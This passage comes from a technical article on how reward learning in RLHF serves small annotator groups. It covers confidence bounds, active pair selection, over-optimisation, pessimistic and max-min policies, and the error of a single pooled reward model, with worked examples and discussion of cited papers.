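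A GPT-4o judge labelled every dataset as an annotator who always favoured one particular value would. According to the same judge, models fine-tuned on either of the first two datasets beat their original versions about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated responses won about 70 to 90% of the time. Sampling from 20 more models had helped much less than asking one model for varied responses.

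The judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of comparisons for one dimension of values and 78% for the other, so the win rates are a poor measure of how satisfied real people would be. They are still good evidence about missing contrasts, because only the candidate responses changed, not the prompts or the judge.

### What λ does to an untested direction

A positive λ makes the ellipsoid finite in every direction, but it adds no information about the group. With the λ that Zhu and colleagues recommend when some directions are untested, the half-length along each of those directions is

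$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt\lambda}=\sqrt2\,CB$$

This does not depend on N<sub>u</sub>. It comes entirely from the assumption that the weight vector has length at most B, so a million comparisons that never tested sentiment would leave it unchanged.

In Zhu and colleagues' procedure, λ affects only how the bound measures error. Developers often also add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss when they fit the weights, which is called ridge regularization. In an untested direction, every value of the weight fits the comparisons equally well, so the penalty makes the fitted weight exactly zero. Gradient descent that starts from zero also leaves this weight at zero, even without a penalty, because each comparison moves the weights only along its own feature difference.

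A fitted weight of zero doesn't show whether the group is indifferent to a feature or was never asked about it. If the five sentiment comparisons were missing from the example, the reward model would typically have weights of about 0.3 on brevity and 0 on sentiment. It would predict that members choose the briefer response over the more positive one about 57% of the time, when they actually do so 40% of the time.

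The penalty also shrinks the model's estimates of preferences that few comparisons tested. With all 100 comparisons and λ = 0.01, it reduces a brevity weight from 0.3 to about 0.29 and a sentiment weight from 0.7 to about 0.39, so the group would appear to value the two traits almost equally.

Even so, the penalty can be worthwhile. By the same approximation, it reduces the expected squared error of the sentiment weight from 0.80 to about 0.34, because a cautious guess is more accurate than an estimate from five noisy judgements. But reporting the weight without its uncertainty would make it look like a measured mild preference when it is mostly a default.

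### Choosing the next comparison

A developer who is still collecting data can choose pairs that test the long axes of the ellipsoid. Zhu and colleagues' bound leads to a simple rule, which is to ask about the pair whose feature difference the past comparisons cover least:

$$\max_{x,\,y,\,y'}\;\big\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

Suppose the developer in the example can ask about any of the three pairs in the table above. Their coverage norms are 1.03, 4.47 and 4.59, so under the rule the developer would ask about the pair with the largest norm, a more positive response against a briefer one. One judgement on that pair would reduce the standard error of their reward difference from 0.92 to 0.83, and that of the sentiment weight from 0.89 to 0.82. One more brevity comparison would leave the sentiment weight's standard error unchanged and reduce the brevity weight's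 from 0.205 to 0.204.

Planning all 100 comparisons this way, with 50 on brevity and 50 on sentiment, would have helped far more. The standard error for the choice between the two would have been 0.40, and the original mix would need about 526 comparisons to match that.

Statisticians call this even split D-optimal when only those two kinds of pair are available, because it minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that, under such a design, the largest squared coverage norm among the available pairs equals d, the number of features. No design can make it smaller, because the average squared norm over the chosen comparisons is always d. Here d is 2, so the largest coverage norm falls from 4.47 to 1.41.

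The calculation must use the group's own covariance. Suppose the other 9,900 comparisons are evenly divided between brevity and sentiment. The coverage norms in the pooled data are then 1.41 for brevity and 1.42 for sentiment, so a developer who checked only the pooled covariance would not notice that the minority had judged just five sentiment pairs. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that choose both annotators and pairs, usually according to how reliably each annotator follows a shared reward. Members of a small group whose preferences differ from that reward would look unreliable, so such methods could leave them out.

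Minimizing uncertainty everywhere may waste comparisons, however. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that two responses can be ranked despite a wide interval if the whole interval lies on one side of zero. Their criterion favours pairs whose ranking is still in doubt by dividing the uncertainty in each reward difference by the size of the difference. In the example, this ratio is 0.7 for brevity, 1.3 for sentiment and 2.3 for the choice between them, so it favours the last pair much more strongly than the coverage norm does. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data. But RLHF also depends on the size of each reward difference, which affects how strongly the policy favours the better response. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore studies how dividing a budget among pairs affects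 the trained model's performance.

### Does active selection help in practice?

The clearest benefit so far comes from experiments with individual users, who resemble very small groups. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) introduces a method that maintains a confidence set for one user's weights. At each step, the user compares the response that currently scores best with the one that could beat it by the largest margin under some weights still in the set.

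They tested it with 960 participants. On questions about food, participants who followed their own preferences made ten comparisons each. In 85.8% of sessions, they preferred the response selected at the end to the model's default answer. The rate was 76.7% when the pairs were random. For images, after 20 comparisons, the rates were 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

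This method is hard to apply directly to groups for two reasons. It assumes every answer is free of noise, which is plausible for one person in a short session but not for a group that splits 57 to 43. It also begins with a varied pool of responses. Pădurean and colleagues produced half of each pool by asking the model to think of different interests a user might have and write a response for each. Active selection can only choose among the contrasts in its pool, so if a developer's model never writes religious replies, the developer needs to generate some before any selection rule can help.

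In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, with automated judges choosing between responses that the model wrote during training. Active selection did not produce consistently higher win rates than random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The exception was a small Gemma model. Training it on random pairs sometimes badly damaged its general abilities, and active selection largely prevented this.

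The result from Oh and colleagues is at most weak evidence against the coverage rule, because their method selected pairs with the largest predicted reward difference, and such pairs provide little information relative to the size of their feature difference. They think random selection did well because the model's own responses were already varied enough. That explanation is less likely to hold for a minority whose preferred responses the model rarely writes, and the experiments did not include groups with different preferences.

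*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) selects comparisons by group only after annotators have answered. It keeps a minority group's comparison only if a global reward model scores the response the group rejected above the one the group chose. This filter is meant to remove generic preferences and leave those distinctive to the group.

Selecting comparisons by the annotator's answer can seriously bias the data when choices are noisy. Suppose the global model also prefers brevity, and in about 40 of the minority's 95 brevity comparisons the annotator happens to choose the longer response. The filter would keep those 40 and discard the other 55, so in the remaining data a group that likes brevity would choose the longer response every time. The method also weights the comparisons and starts from an existing model, which may limit the damage. Zhu and colleagues'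 rule avoids this bias because it selects pairs by their features, before anyone has judged them.

A developer who cannot find enough minority annotators might ask a language model to judge the selected pairs instead. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that active selection can expose errors that balance out in the original mix of comparisons. For example, if a judge misunderstands the group's view of sentiment but not of brevity, its mistakes affect 5% of comparisons in the original data and half of them after the pairs are split evenly between the two features. The reward model would then learn the judge's mistake most effectively from the best-designed set of pairs.

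### Features that change during training

The analysis so far assumes fixed features, but neural reward models usually learn their features along with the final weights. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal selection to such models by treating the outputs just before the last layer as the features. Training changes those outputs, and therefore Σ<sub>u</sub>, so a pair that looked informative before an update may no longer look informative afterwards. Liu and colleagues write that researchers have not fully studied how well these local approximations work for deep networks.

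Changes to the features during training can also hide a gap in coverage. Features that help predict the majority's choices may grow, while a feature that matters mainly to the minority shrinks. Suppose the sentiment feature shrinks to a tenth of its original scale and λ is 0.01. The coverage norm of a one-unit difference in sentiment falls from 4.1 to 0.98, slightly below the 1.02 for brevity. Sentiment now appears better covered than brevity, although the group has still judged only five sentiment pairs. To represent the group's true preference, the sentiment weight would have to rise from 0.7 to 7, which a limit of 1 on the weight vector's length would not allow.

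Mukherjee and colleagues take their features from a frozen language model, which keeps Σ<sub>u</sub> stable, so the linear theory applies better. But a frozen model may not represent the trait that matters to the group. If a religious and a secular reply have almost the same features, even a direct comparison between them will have little effect on the estimate.

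## How reward error becomes a worse policy for the group

People in a group read a model's responses and never see its reward estimates, so an error in those estimates harms them only if it changes the responses. Mukherjee and colleagues measure this harm by the per-group loss, the expected reward that a policy gives up against the best policy for that group:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_u(\pi)=J_u(\pi_u^*)-J_u(\pi),\qquad J_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\theta_u^{\top}\phi(x,y)\big]$$

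J<sub>u</sub>(π) is the expected reward of policy π, calculated with the group's true weights. The best policy, π<sub>u</sub>*, answers every prompt with the response that the group likes most. J<sub>u</sub> leaves out the KL penalty, although training includes it.

### When an error changes the choice

A greedy policy gives the response with the highest estimated reward, so the group loses nothing if the best response still ranks first, however wrong the estimates are. Suppose the minority's true weights are 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on sentiment, but the fitted weights are 0.1 and 2.0. The reward model would greatly overestimate the group's taste for positive responses, but the policy would still choose a more positive response over a briefer one, as the group prefers. Fitted weights of 0.35 and 0.33 are much closer to the true ones, yet they would reverse the choice and reduce the group's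 reward by 0.4.

In the running example, the policy chooses between a concise, flat response and a longer, more positive one. The positive response is better for the minority by 0.4, and the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.92. The greedy policy therefore makes the wrong choice 33% of the time by the normal approximation, for an expected loss of 0.13. Counting the possible results of the five sentiment judgements gives 31%. With 9,900 comparisons in the same proportions, the standard error is 0.09 and the policy chooses wrongly less than once in 100,000 times.

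For two responses with a true difference g and a standard error s, the expected loss is

$$g\,\Phi(-g/s)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tiny difference costs little even when the policy gets it wrong, and a large one is hard to get wrong. The loss peaks at 0.17s, when g is about three quarters of s. This peak shrinks with the standard error, so for a given coverage it falls as one over the square root of N<sub>u</sub>.

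### Why optimisation finds overestimated responses

The policy selects responses by their estimated reward, so it tends to select those whose reward is overestimated. With the minority's 100 comparisons, the reward model predicts that the chosen response beats the other by 0.80 on average, but the true average advantage is 0.13. With 9,900 comparisons, the predicted and true averages are both 0.40.

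The gap between the highest estimated reward and that response's true reward grows with the number of candidates. If 100 responses are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.9, the highest estimate will be about 2.3 too high. When some responses have larger errors than others, one of them usually gets the highest estimate, so choosing by estimated reward favours responses that differ in ways the group's comparisons hardly tested.

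Researchers call the result over-optimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell.

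Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of preference data affects this pattern. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation τ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can improve on the reference policy by at most

$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

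The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by roughly τ√(2 log m). Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit, and Aouad and colleagues warn that doing so risks over-optimisation. They therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM).

If all responses are relevant to every prompt, this threshold is 5.3 for the minority's 100 comparisons and 9.9 for the majority's 9,900. The majority's maximum gain is then 1.4 times the minority's, or 2.2 times if p is 1%. These ratios are much smaller than the tenfold difference in estimation error, but they compare the most that any policy could gain, and a policy may gain much less. A developer who sets one KL limit to suit the majority's data lets the policy move further than the minority's data support.

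Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99% of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 80% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M fitted about as well as the √log M curve, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. This is good evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but it comes from one artificial annotator with no groups.

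More data of the same kind may not stop over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as a distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but scores those of a policy that training has since changed. If the reward model cannot represent people's true reward exactly, unlimited data will give the best approximation for the starting policy's responses, which may be a poor approximation for the changed policy's responses. The linear theory avoids this problem only by assuming that the true reward is linear in the features.

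Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model during training and give more weight to comparisons whose two responses have become more likely under the current policy. They report better policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, without any new labels. This is unlikely to help a group with very few comparisons that test a particular direction. If all five of the minority's sentiment comparisons counted ten times as much, the maximum likelihood estimate of the sentiment weight would not change, because it would still come from the same five judgements.

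### A dataset on which the greedy policy keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy can fail however many comparisons it learns from (their Theorem 3.9). Their example has one prompt and four responses, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

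Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one, between B and C, is the only one that involves a difference in the first feature. C is better than B by 1, but the annotator has a 27% chance of picking B. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is almost always positive. Then A has a higher estimated reward than D, and B has a higher one than C, so the greedy policy chooses A or B and loses at least 1.

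By the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above one. One step of the proof holds only for n above 500, but the result does not depend on that step, which limits the second weight. The greedy policy's mistake depends on the sign of the first weight. Because the method restricts the length of the weight vector, a small sample can make the first weight negative despite the annotator's mistake, but the probability of this is at most about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 at every sample size.

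For a group, n is N<sub>u</sub>, and the theorem applies to large groups as well as small ones. A group with a million comparisons can do as badly as a group with ten if only one of the million tests the feature that matters. But the example is artificial because the number of useful comparisons stays at one as the dataset grows. If that number grew in proportion to the dataset, as it does in the running example, the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly.

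### What pessimism guarantees

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward that the confidence bound allows. Write φ̄(π) for the average features of a policy's responses and v for the reference vector. Leaving aside the limit on the weight vector's length, the pessimistic value is

$$\hat J_u(\pi)=\hat\theta_u^{\top}\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)-\varepsilon\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

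A policy's pessimistic value is the point estimate minus the product of the bound's width and the coverage norm of the policy's responses. The pessimistic policy π̂ has the highest such value.

The guarantee (Theorem 3.2) follows in three steps. Suppose the confidence set contains the true weights, and measure all rewards from v. The pessimistic value of π̂ can't exceed its true value. It is also at least as high as the pessimistic value of the best policy, since π̂ has the highest of all. And the pessimistic value of the best policy is below its true value by at most twice the subtracted term. Together, these give

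$$\mathrm{Loss}_u(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\varepsilon\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi_u^*)-v\big\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

Only the coverage of the best policy's responses matters here, because the wide bounds on poorly tested bad responses keep the policy from choosing them by mistake. In the four-response example, the coverage norm of the first feature grows as √n while ε shrinks as 1/√n, so the deduction for A and B never disappears. The second feature is well tested, so the deduction for D and the loss both fall towards zero as n grows.

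Could another method do much better? Consider all problems in which the coverage norm of the best policy is at most Λ. Zhu and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.10) that, for some choice of features, every method has an expected loss of at least a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{d/N_u}$$

on some problem in this class. Pessimism achieves the same rate, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. For a group, doubling the coverage norm is as harmful as losing three quarters of its comparisons.

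The theorem requires N<sub>u</sub> to exceed a constant times dΛ². With 4,096 features, Λ = 2 and a constant of 1, that is about 16,000 comparisons, which many minority groups would not have. The upper bound is also loose for small groups. In the running example, it limits the minority's loss to 4.8, but the wrong choice causes a loss of only 0.4. Even with 9,900 comparisons, the limit would still be 0.48.

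### What pessimism does for a minority

When the pessimistic policy chooses between the concise response and the positive one, it measures both relative to a response with neither trait. With the approximate bound of 0.52, it deducts 0.53 from the concise response's estimate and 2.3 from the positive one's. It therefore chooses the concise response unless the positive one's point estimate is at least 1.8 higher, which happens only 6% of the time. The table compares this policy with the greedy one and adds a second group that dislikes positive responses as much as the first group likes them.

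| True sentiment weight | Better response | Expected loss, greedy policy | Expected loss, pessimistic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Positive | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| −0.7 | Concise | 0.14 | 0.001 |

Pessimism almost eliminates a group's loss when the group prefers the well-tested response and nearly triples it when the group prefers the poorly tested one. This agrees with the theorem. Zhu and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds if any other policy replaces the best one on both sides of the inequality. The pessimistic policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose responses the group has tested well. In this example, that well-tested policy is to always write the concise response.

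With only two candidates, the greedy policy has the lower average loss over these two groups. Pessimism helps more when there are more poorly tested candidates, since some of them will nearly always have inflated estimates. But it cannot recover a preference the group had little chance to express. The minority would need about 2,000 comparisons in the same proportions, 100 of them on sentiment, before the pessimistic policy chose the positive response more than half the time.

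### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Few developers compute a confidence set for a large network, but most use the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty as another way to introduce pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses like those that annotators judged.

With the penalty, the policy produces a mix of the two responses, so an error can increase the minority's loss without reversing the ranking. Suppose β = 0.2 and the reference policy produces the two responses equally often. If the estimated difference equals the true difference of 0.4, the trained policy produces the positive response 88% of the time, and the minority's loss is 0.05. If the estimated difference is 0.1, the ranking is still right, but the share drops to 62% and the loss triples.

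For small groups, the penalty is a seriously limited substitute for pessimism because it does not depend on who made the comparisons. It is equally strong whether 5 or 495 of a group's judgements concerned sentiment. If the reference policy often writes positive responses, the penalty does little to protect a group that has rarely judged such responses.

The KL penalty can also limit how often the policy writes a response that the group has clearly asked for. If the reference policy writes the positive response only 10% of the time, a policy trained on the group's exact reward would still write it only 45% of the time. A smaller β would raise this share, but would also make the policy more sensitive to reward errors everywhere else.

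### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

So far each group has had a policy of its own. When everyone shares one policy, the developer has to decide whose reward matters most. Mukherjee and colleagues, like Chakraborty and colleagues before them, maximise the reward of whichever group receives least:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\Big\{J_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

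In practice, training uses estimated rewards instead of the true ones, so it may favour the wrong group. Suppose a policy's responses are one unit more positive than a neutral response. The true reward is 0.7 for the minority and 1.2 for the majority, so the minority is worse off. The standard errors of the estimates are 0.89 for the minority and 0.09 for the majority, and the estimates rank the groups in the wrong order 29% of the time. When that happens, training optimises the policy for the majority because the reward model has overestimated the minority's reward.

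Pessimistic estimates produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the majority's reward is only 0.2, making it the worst-off group. Subtracting the confidence bounds lowers the minority's estimate by 2.3 and the majority's by 0.2, so the minority appears worst off 96% of the time. A policy can then raise the minority's pessimistic estimate by writing responses that the group has tested thoroughly, whether or not the group likes them best. This weakens the argument that pessimism is a sensible precaution for people about whom the developer knows little.

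In Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm, the deduction depends on the covariance of everyone's comparisons and is the same for every group, so it never changes which group appears worst off under a given policy. Using the same deduction is justified only if the estimates are equally reliable for all groups, which depends on whether the groups share traits in the way the method assumes.

### Comparing reward levels between groups

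Even with perfect estimates, comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and that constant can change which group has the lowest reward.

Suppose the majority cares only about brevity, with a weight of 1, and the minority has its usual weights. A policy writes the positive response with probability q and the concise one otherwise. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy depends entirely on which response counts as zero:

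| Response with zero reward | Minority's reward | Majority's reward | Max-min value of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with neither trait | 0.3 + 0.4q | 1 − q | 50% |
| The concise response | 0.4q | −q | 0% |
| The positive response | −0.4(1 − q) | 1 − q | 100% |

All three conventions fit the comparisons equally well. A linear reward model gives zero reward to a response whose features are all zero, but that zero point is an accident of how the network represents text, so it doesn't settle which convention to use.

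Minimising the largest per-group loss avoids this problem, because subtracting one expected reward from another cancels the constant. In the example, this gives q = 29%. The answer still depends on the length of each group's weight vector, which reflects both the consistency and the strength of the group's preferences.

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate estimating each group's reward from choosing a rule to combine the rewards. They keep the group labels, estimate the groups' rewards together through a shared representation, and then choose a policy pessimistically under one of three rules. The utilitarian rule adds the groups' rewards, the Nash rule multiplies them, and the egalitarian rule takes the lowest.

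Each rule has a proven finite-sample bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. The bounds require that the comparisons cover the relevant responses, that the groups' preferences are diverse enough to reveal the shared representation, and that the reward model can express the true rewards. The groups must also be known and stable, and their members must answer honestly. The bounds therefore don't apply to a group that has never judged the relevant responses, whichever rule the developer picks.

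Their example shows how much reward levels matter. Half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The Nash and egalitarian rules both select B. Adding 1 to all of the first half's rewards changes none of that half's choices, but it makes both rules select C.

Zhong and colleagues also study preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For these preferences, they look for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any alternative. This method uses only the probabilities of winning, so the groups' rewards don't need a common zero.

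### How many comparisons does it take to identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough for a nearly optimal max-min policy (Theorem 4.2). One part of their answer grows as 1/α², where α is the shortfall that the developer will accept, as it does for a single group. The other part is the cost of identifying the worst-off group and grows roughly as

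$$\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal Y|+2}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^{4}$$

where |𝒴| is the number of possible responses and Δ<sub>min</sub> measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. Halving Δ<sub>min</sub> would require 16 times as many comparisons. When the gap is small, their formula is larger still by a logarithmic factor, and "small" includes anything up to 74% of log|𝒴| + 2.

Δ<sub>min</sub> is a difference in entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For each group, Mukherjee and colleagues take the best policy for that group alone under the KL penalty, which they call its Gibbs distribution:

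$$\nu_u(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_u(x)}$$

Z<sub>u</sub>(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. According to their Lemma 4.1, the group whose Gibbs distribution has the highest entropy is always the worst off.

This claim is false in general. Suppose one group gives each of two responses a reward of 1, while another gives them 0 and 0.9. The second group is worse off under every policy. But if the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the first group's Gibbs distribution is uniform and has the higher entropy, so the lemma wrongly implies that the first group is worse off.

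The proof goes wrong in two places. A group's value in the max-min objective is

$$J_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_u(x)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_u)\big]$$

The proof drops log Z<sub>u</sub>, which differs between groups and contains the level of each group's rewards. The remaining term is a cross-entropy, the average of −log ν<sub>u</sub> over the max-min policy's responses. The proof replaces it with the entropy of ν<sub>u</sub>, which averages the same quantity over the group's own Gibbs distribution.

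The proof does not establish the fourth-power result, because that result relies on the lemma. A developer also may not need to identify the worst-off group. If two groups have almost the same reward, mistaking one for the other hardly changes the minimum reward across groups. If the estimated reward of every group is within e of the truth for every policy, then the policy with the highest estimated minimum falls short of the best possible minimum by at most 2e, even if the developer misidentifies the worst-off group.

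Small groups rarely have estimates that accurate for every policy, but pessimism weakens the requirement. Let π° be the true max-min policy and ε<sub>u</sub> the width of group u's bound. If every group's bound holds and the zero level of the rewards is fixed in advance, the three steps behind Theorem 3.2 limit the shortfall in the minimum to

$$2\max_u\;\varepsilon_u\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^\circ)\big\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

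This limit depends on the group whose reward is most uncertain under π°, which is the minority in the running example. Small differences between groups do not increase the limit.

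## Sampling error and the error of a single pooled reward model

In the running example, the minority loses reward because its estimate comes from only 100 comparisons. A developer could instead fit one pooled reward model to all 10,000. That estimate would be far more precise, but it would describe a blend of everyone's preferences.

The two approaches have different errors. Sampling error is the difference between a fitted reward and the one that unlimited data of the same kind would produce. For a group's own model, it shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons. Pooling error is the difference between the reward a pooled model would learn from unlimited data and the group's true reward. Adding data does not reduce it if the group's share of the data stays the same.

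### What a pooled model learns from unlimited data

Suppose that both groups judge the same kinds of pairs and the minority supplies a share s of the comparisons. With unlimited data, the pooled model matches the average choice probability across all annotators as closely as it can. When annotators are nearly indifferent, the logistic function is almost a straight line, so averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging weights:

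$$\theta_{\text{pool}}\approx s\,\theta_{\min}+(1-s)\,\theta_{\text{maj}},\qquad \|\theta_{\text{pool}}-\theta_{\min}\|\approx(1-s)\,\Delta$$

Δ is the distance between the two groups' weight vectors. If the majority again cares only about brevity, with a weight of 1, the pooled weights approach 0.993 on brevity and 0.007 on sentiment. The policy then always chooses the concise response over the positive one, and the minority loses 0.4 each time, whether the dataset contains ten thousand comparisons or ten billion. With a greedy policy trained on its own 100 comparisons, the minority loses 0.13 on average.

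The factor 1 − s is 0.90 for a group with 10% of the data and 0.99 for a group with 1%, so making a small group even smaller hardly increases its pooling error. The error depends much more on how far the group's preferences are from everyone else's.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) simulated a population in which 60% prefer concise explanations and 40% prefer verbose ones. As the number of pairwise comparisons grew, standard reward learning led to policies that always wrote concise explanations. Xu and colleagues treat this as the intended outcome because most people prefer them.

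The result reversed when annotators chose from longer lists, and the policies always wrote verbose explanations. Suppose a list contains one verbose explanation and three equally good concise ones. The verbose one receives 40% of the choices, and the other 60% are split evenly among the concise ones. Each concise one therefore receives only 20%, and the verbose one gets the highest reward. A pooled model can thus fail the majority too if the majority's choices are split among near-duplicates.

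Training longer on pooled data can worsen a model's fit to minority preferences. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked reward margins, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, while GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B were trained by direct preference optimization. Margins rose for majority preferences but stayed negative and kept falling for minority preferences.

### A lower bound on the pooling error

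Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a pooled model must be wrong for some group. They measure how much two groups differ by the total variation distance between their preference distributions, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the groups' choice probabilities. In the example, 60% of the minority and 27% of the majority would choose the more positive response over the briefer one, so the distance is 0.33.

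Their argument has three steps. With infinite data, the pooled fit reproduces the average of the groups' preference distributions, weighted by each group's share. Next, choice probabilities cannot change faster than the reward weights allow. If no feature vector is longer than D, changing the weights by some distance changes any choice probability by at most 4D times that distance, so a difference in probabilities implies a difference in weights. Finally, the triangle inequality shows how far the average distribution must lie from group u's own. Together, these give

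$$\|\theta_{\text{pool}}-\theta_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-s_u)}{4D},\qquad \kappa=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\ne u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j)$$

where p<sub>u</sub> is group u's preference distribution and s<sub>u</sub> its share of the data. The number κ compares u's distance from some other group j with the distance from j of the next most distant group. With only two groups, κ is simply the distance between them.

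In the example, D is 1 and the bound is 0.08, while the actual distance is about 0.98. Much of this gap comes from the constant 4D. The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so D/2 could replace 4D, which would raise the bound to 0.65.

The proof also assumes that the average of the groups' preferences follows a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, which is rarely true. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B and B to C, each by a reward difference of 3, and the other half are indifferent among all three. Overall, annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model with those two rates would predict 88% for A over C, but the true rate is 75%. No single reward fits all three rates, so the pooled estimate depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

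The bound is also uninformative when κ is zero or negative. If three groups' preferences are equally far apart, κ is zero for each group, although a pooled model could be wrong for all three. The proof defines the minority as the group with the most distant preferences, whatever its size.

A second theorem extends the result to the policy. It limits from below how much KL-penalized reward a group loses when the policy trains on the pooled model. The printed bound is proportional to κ(1 − s<sub>u</sub>), but the proof supports only its square, which in the example is about a third as large. The proof also drops the constants that make each policy's probabilities sum to one. The expression for a group's value in the previous section gives the loss exactly:

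$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{pool}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\nu_u(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where ν<sub>u</sub> is the best policy for group u under the penalty. The loss is zero only if the pooled policy is the same as ν<sub>u</sub>. The theorem's main conclusion therefore survives: a pooled model that ranks responses differently from the group costs the group some reward, even with infinite data.

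### Clustering annotators and fitting separate rewards

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting one reward model per group, using expectation–maximisation to find the groups, and then training the policy with the max-min objective. The developer chooses the number of groups, and each round of expectation–maximisation assigns every annotator to the group whose model gives the highest probability to that annotator's choices taken together.

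The first test used GPT-2 and film reviews, with 80% of comparisons favouring positive sentiment and 20% favouring brevity. A policy trained on a single reward generated positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy generated positive and concise ones.

The second test used GPT-4 as the annotators and Tulu2-7B as the language model. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table shows how often a single reward model matched each group's preferences, and how often the resulting policy beat the original Tulu2-7B by each group's standards.

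| Training data (school : PhD) | Reward accuracy, school | Reward accuracy, PhD | Win rate, school | Win rate, PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the fall in the smaller group's accuracy happens between ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, which fits the observation that pooling error soon stops depending on size. Accuracy also drops below 50%, meaning that the model usually picks the response the group rejected. Sampling noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, so the model has probably learned another group's preference.

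Across three such pairs of groups, max-min training raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single reward model fitted to 10:1 data. But the max-min reward models were fitted to equally sized groups of 30 training users each. Compared with a single reward model also fitted to balanced data, the gain was only 2 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. So the Tulu2-7B experiment shows the benefit of removing pooling error but does not measure the error from fitting a reward model to a small group.

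*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports a larger gain in a controlled setting. Separating the preference groups during reward learning raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. However, the setting had no noise, which again favours separate models.

### When is a separate model more accurate?

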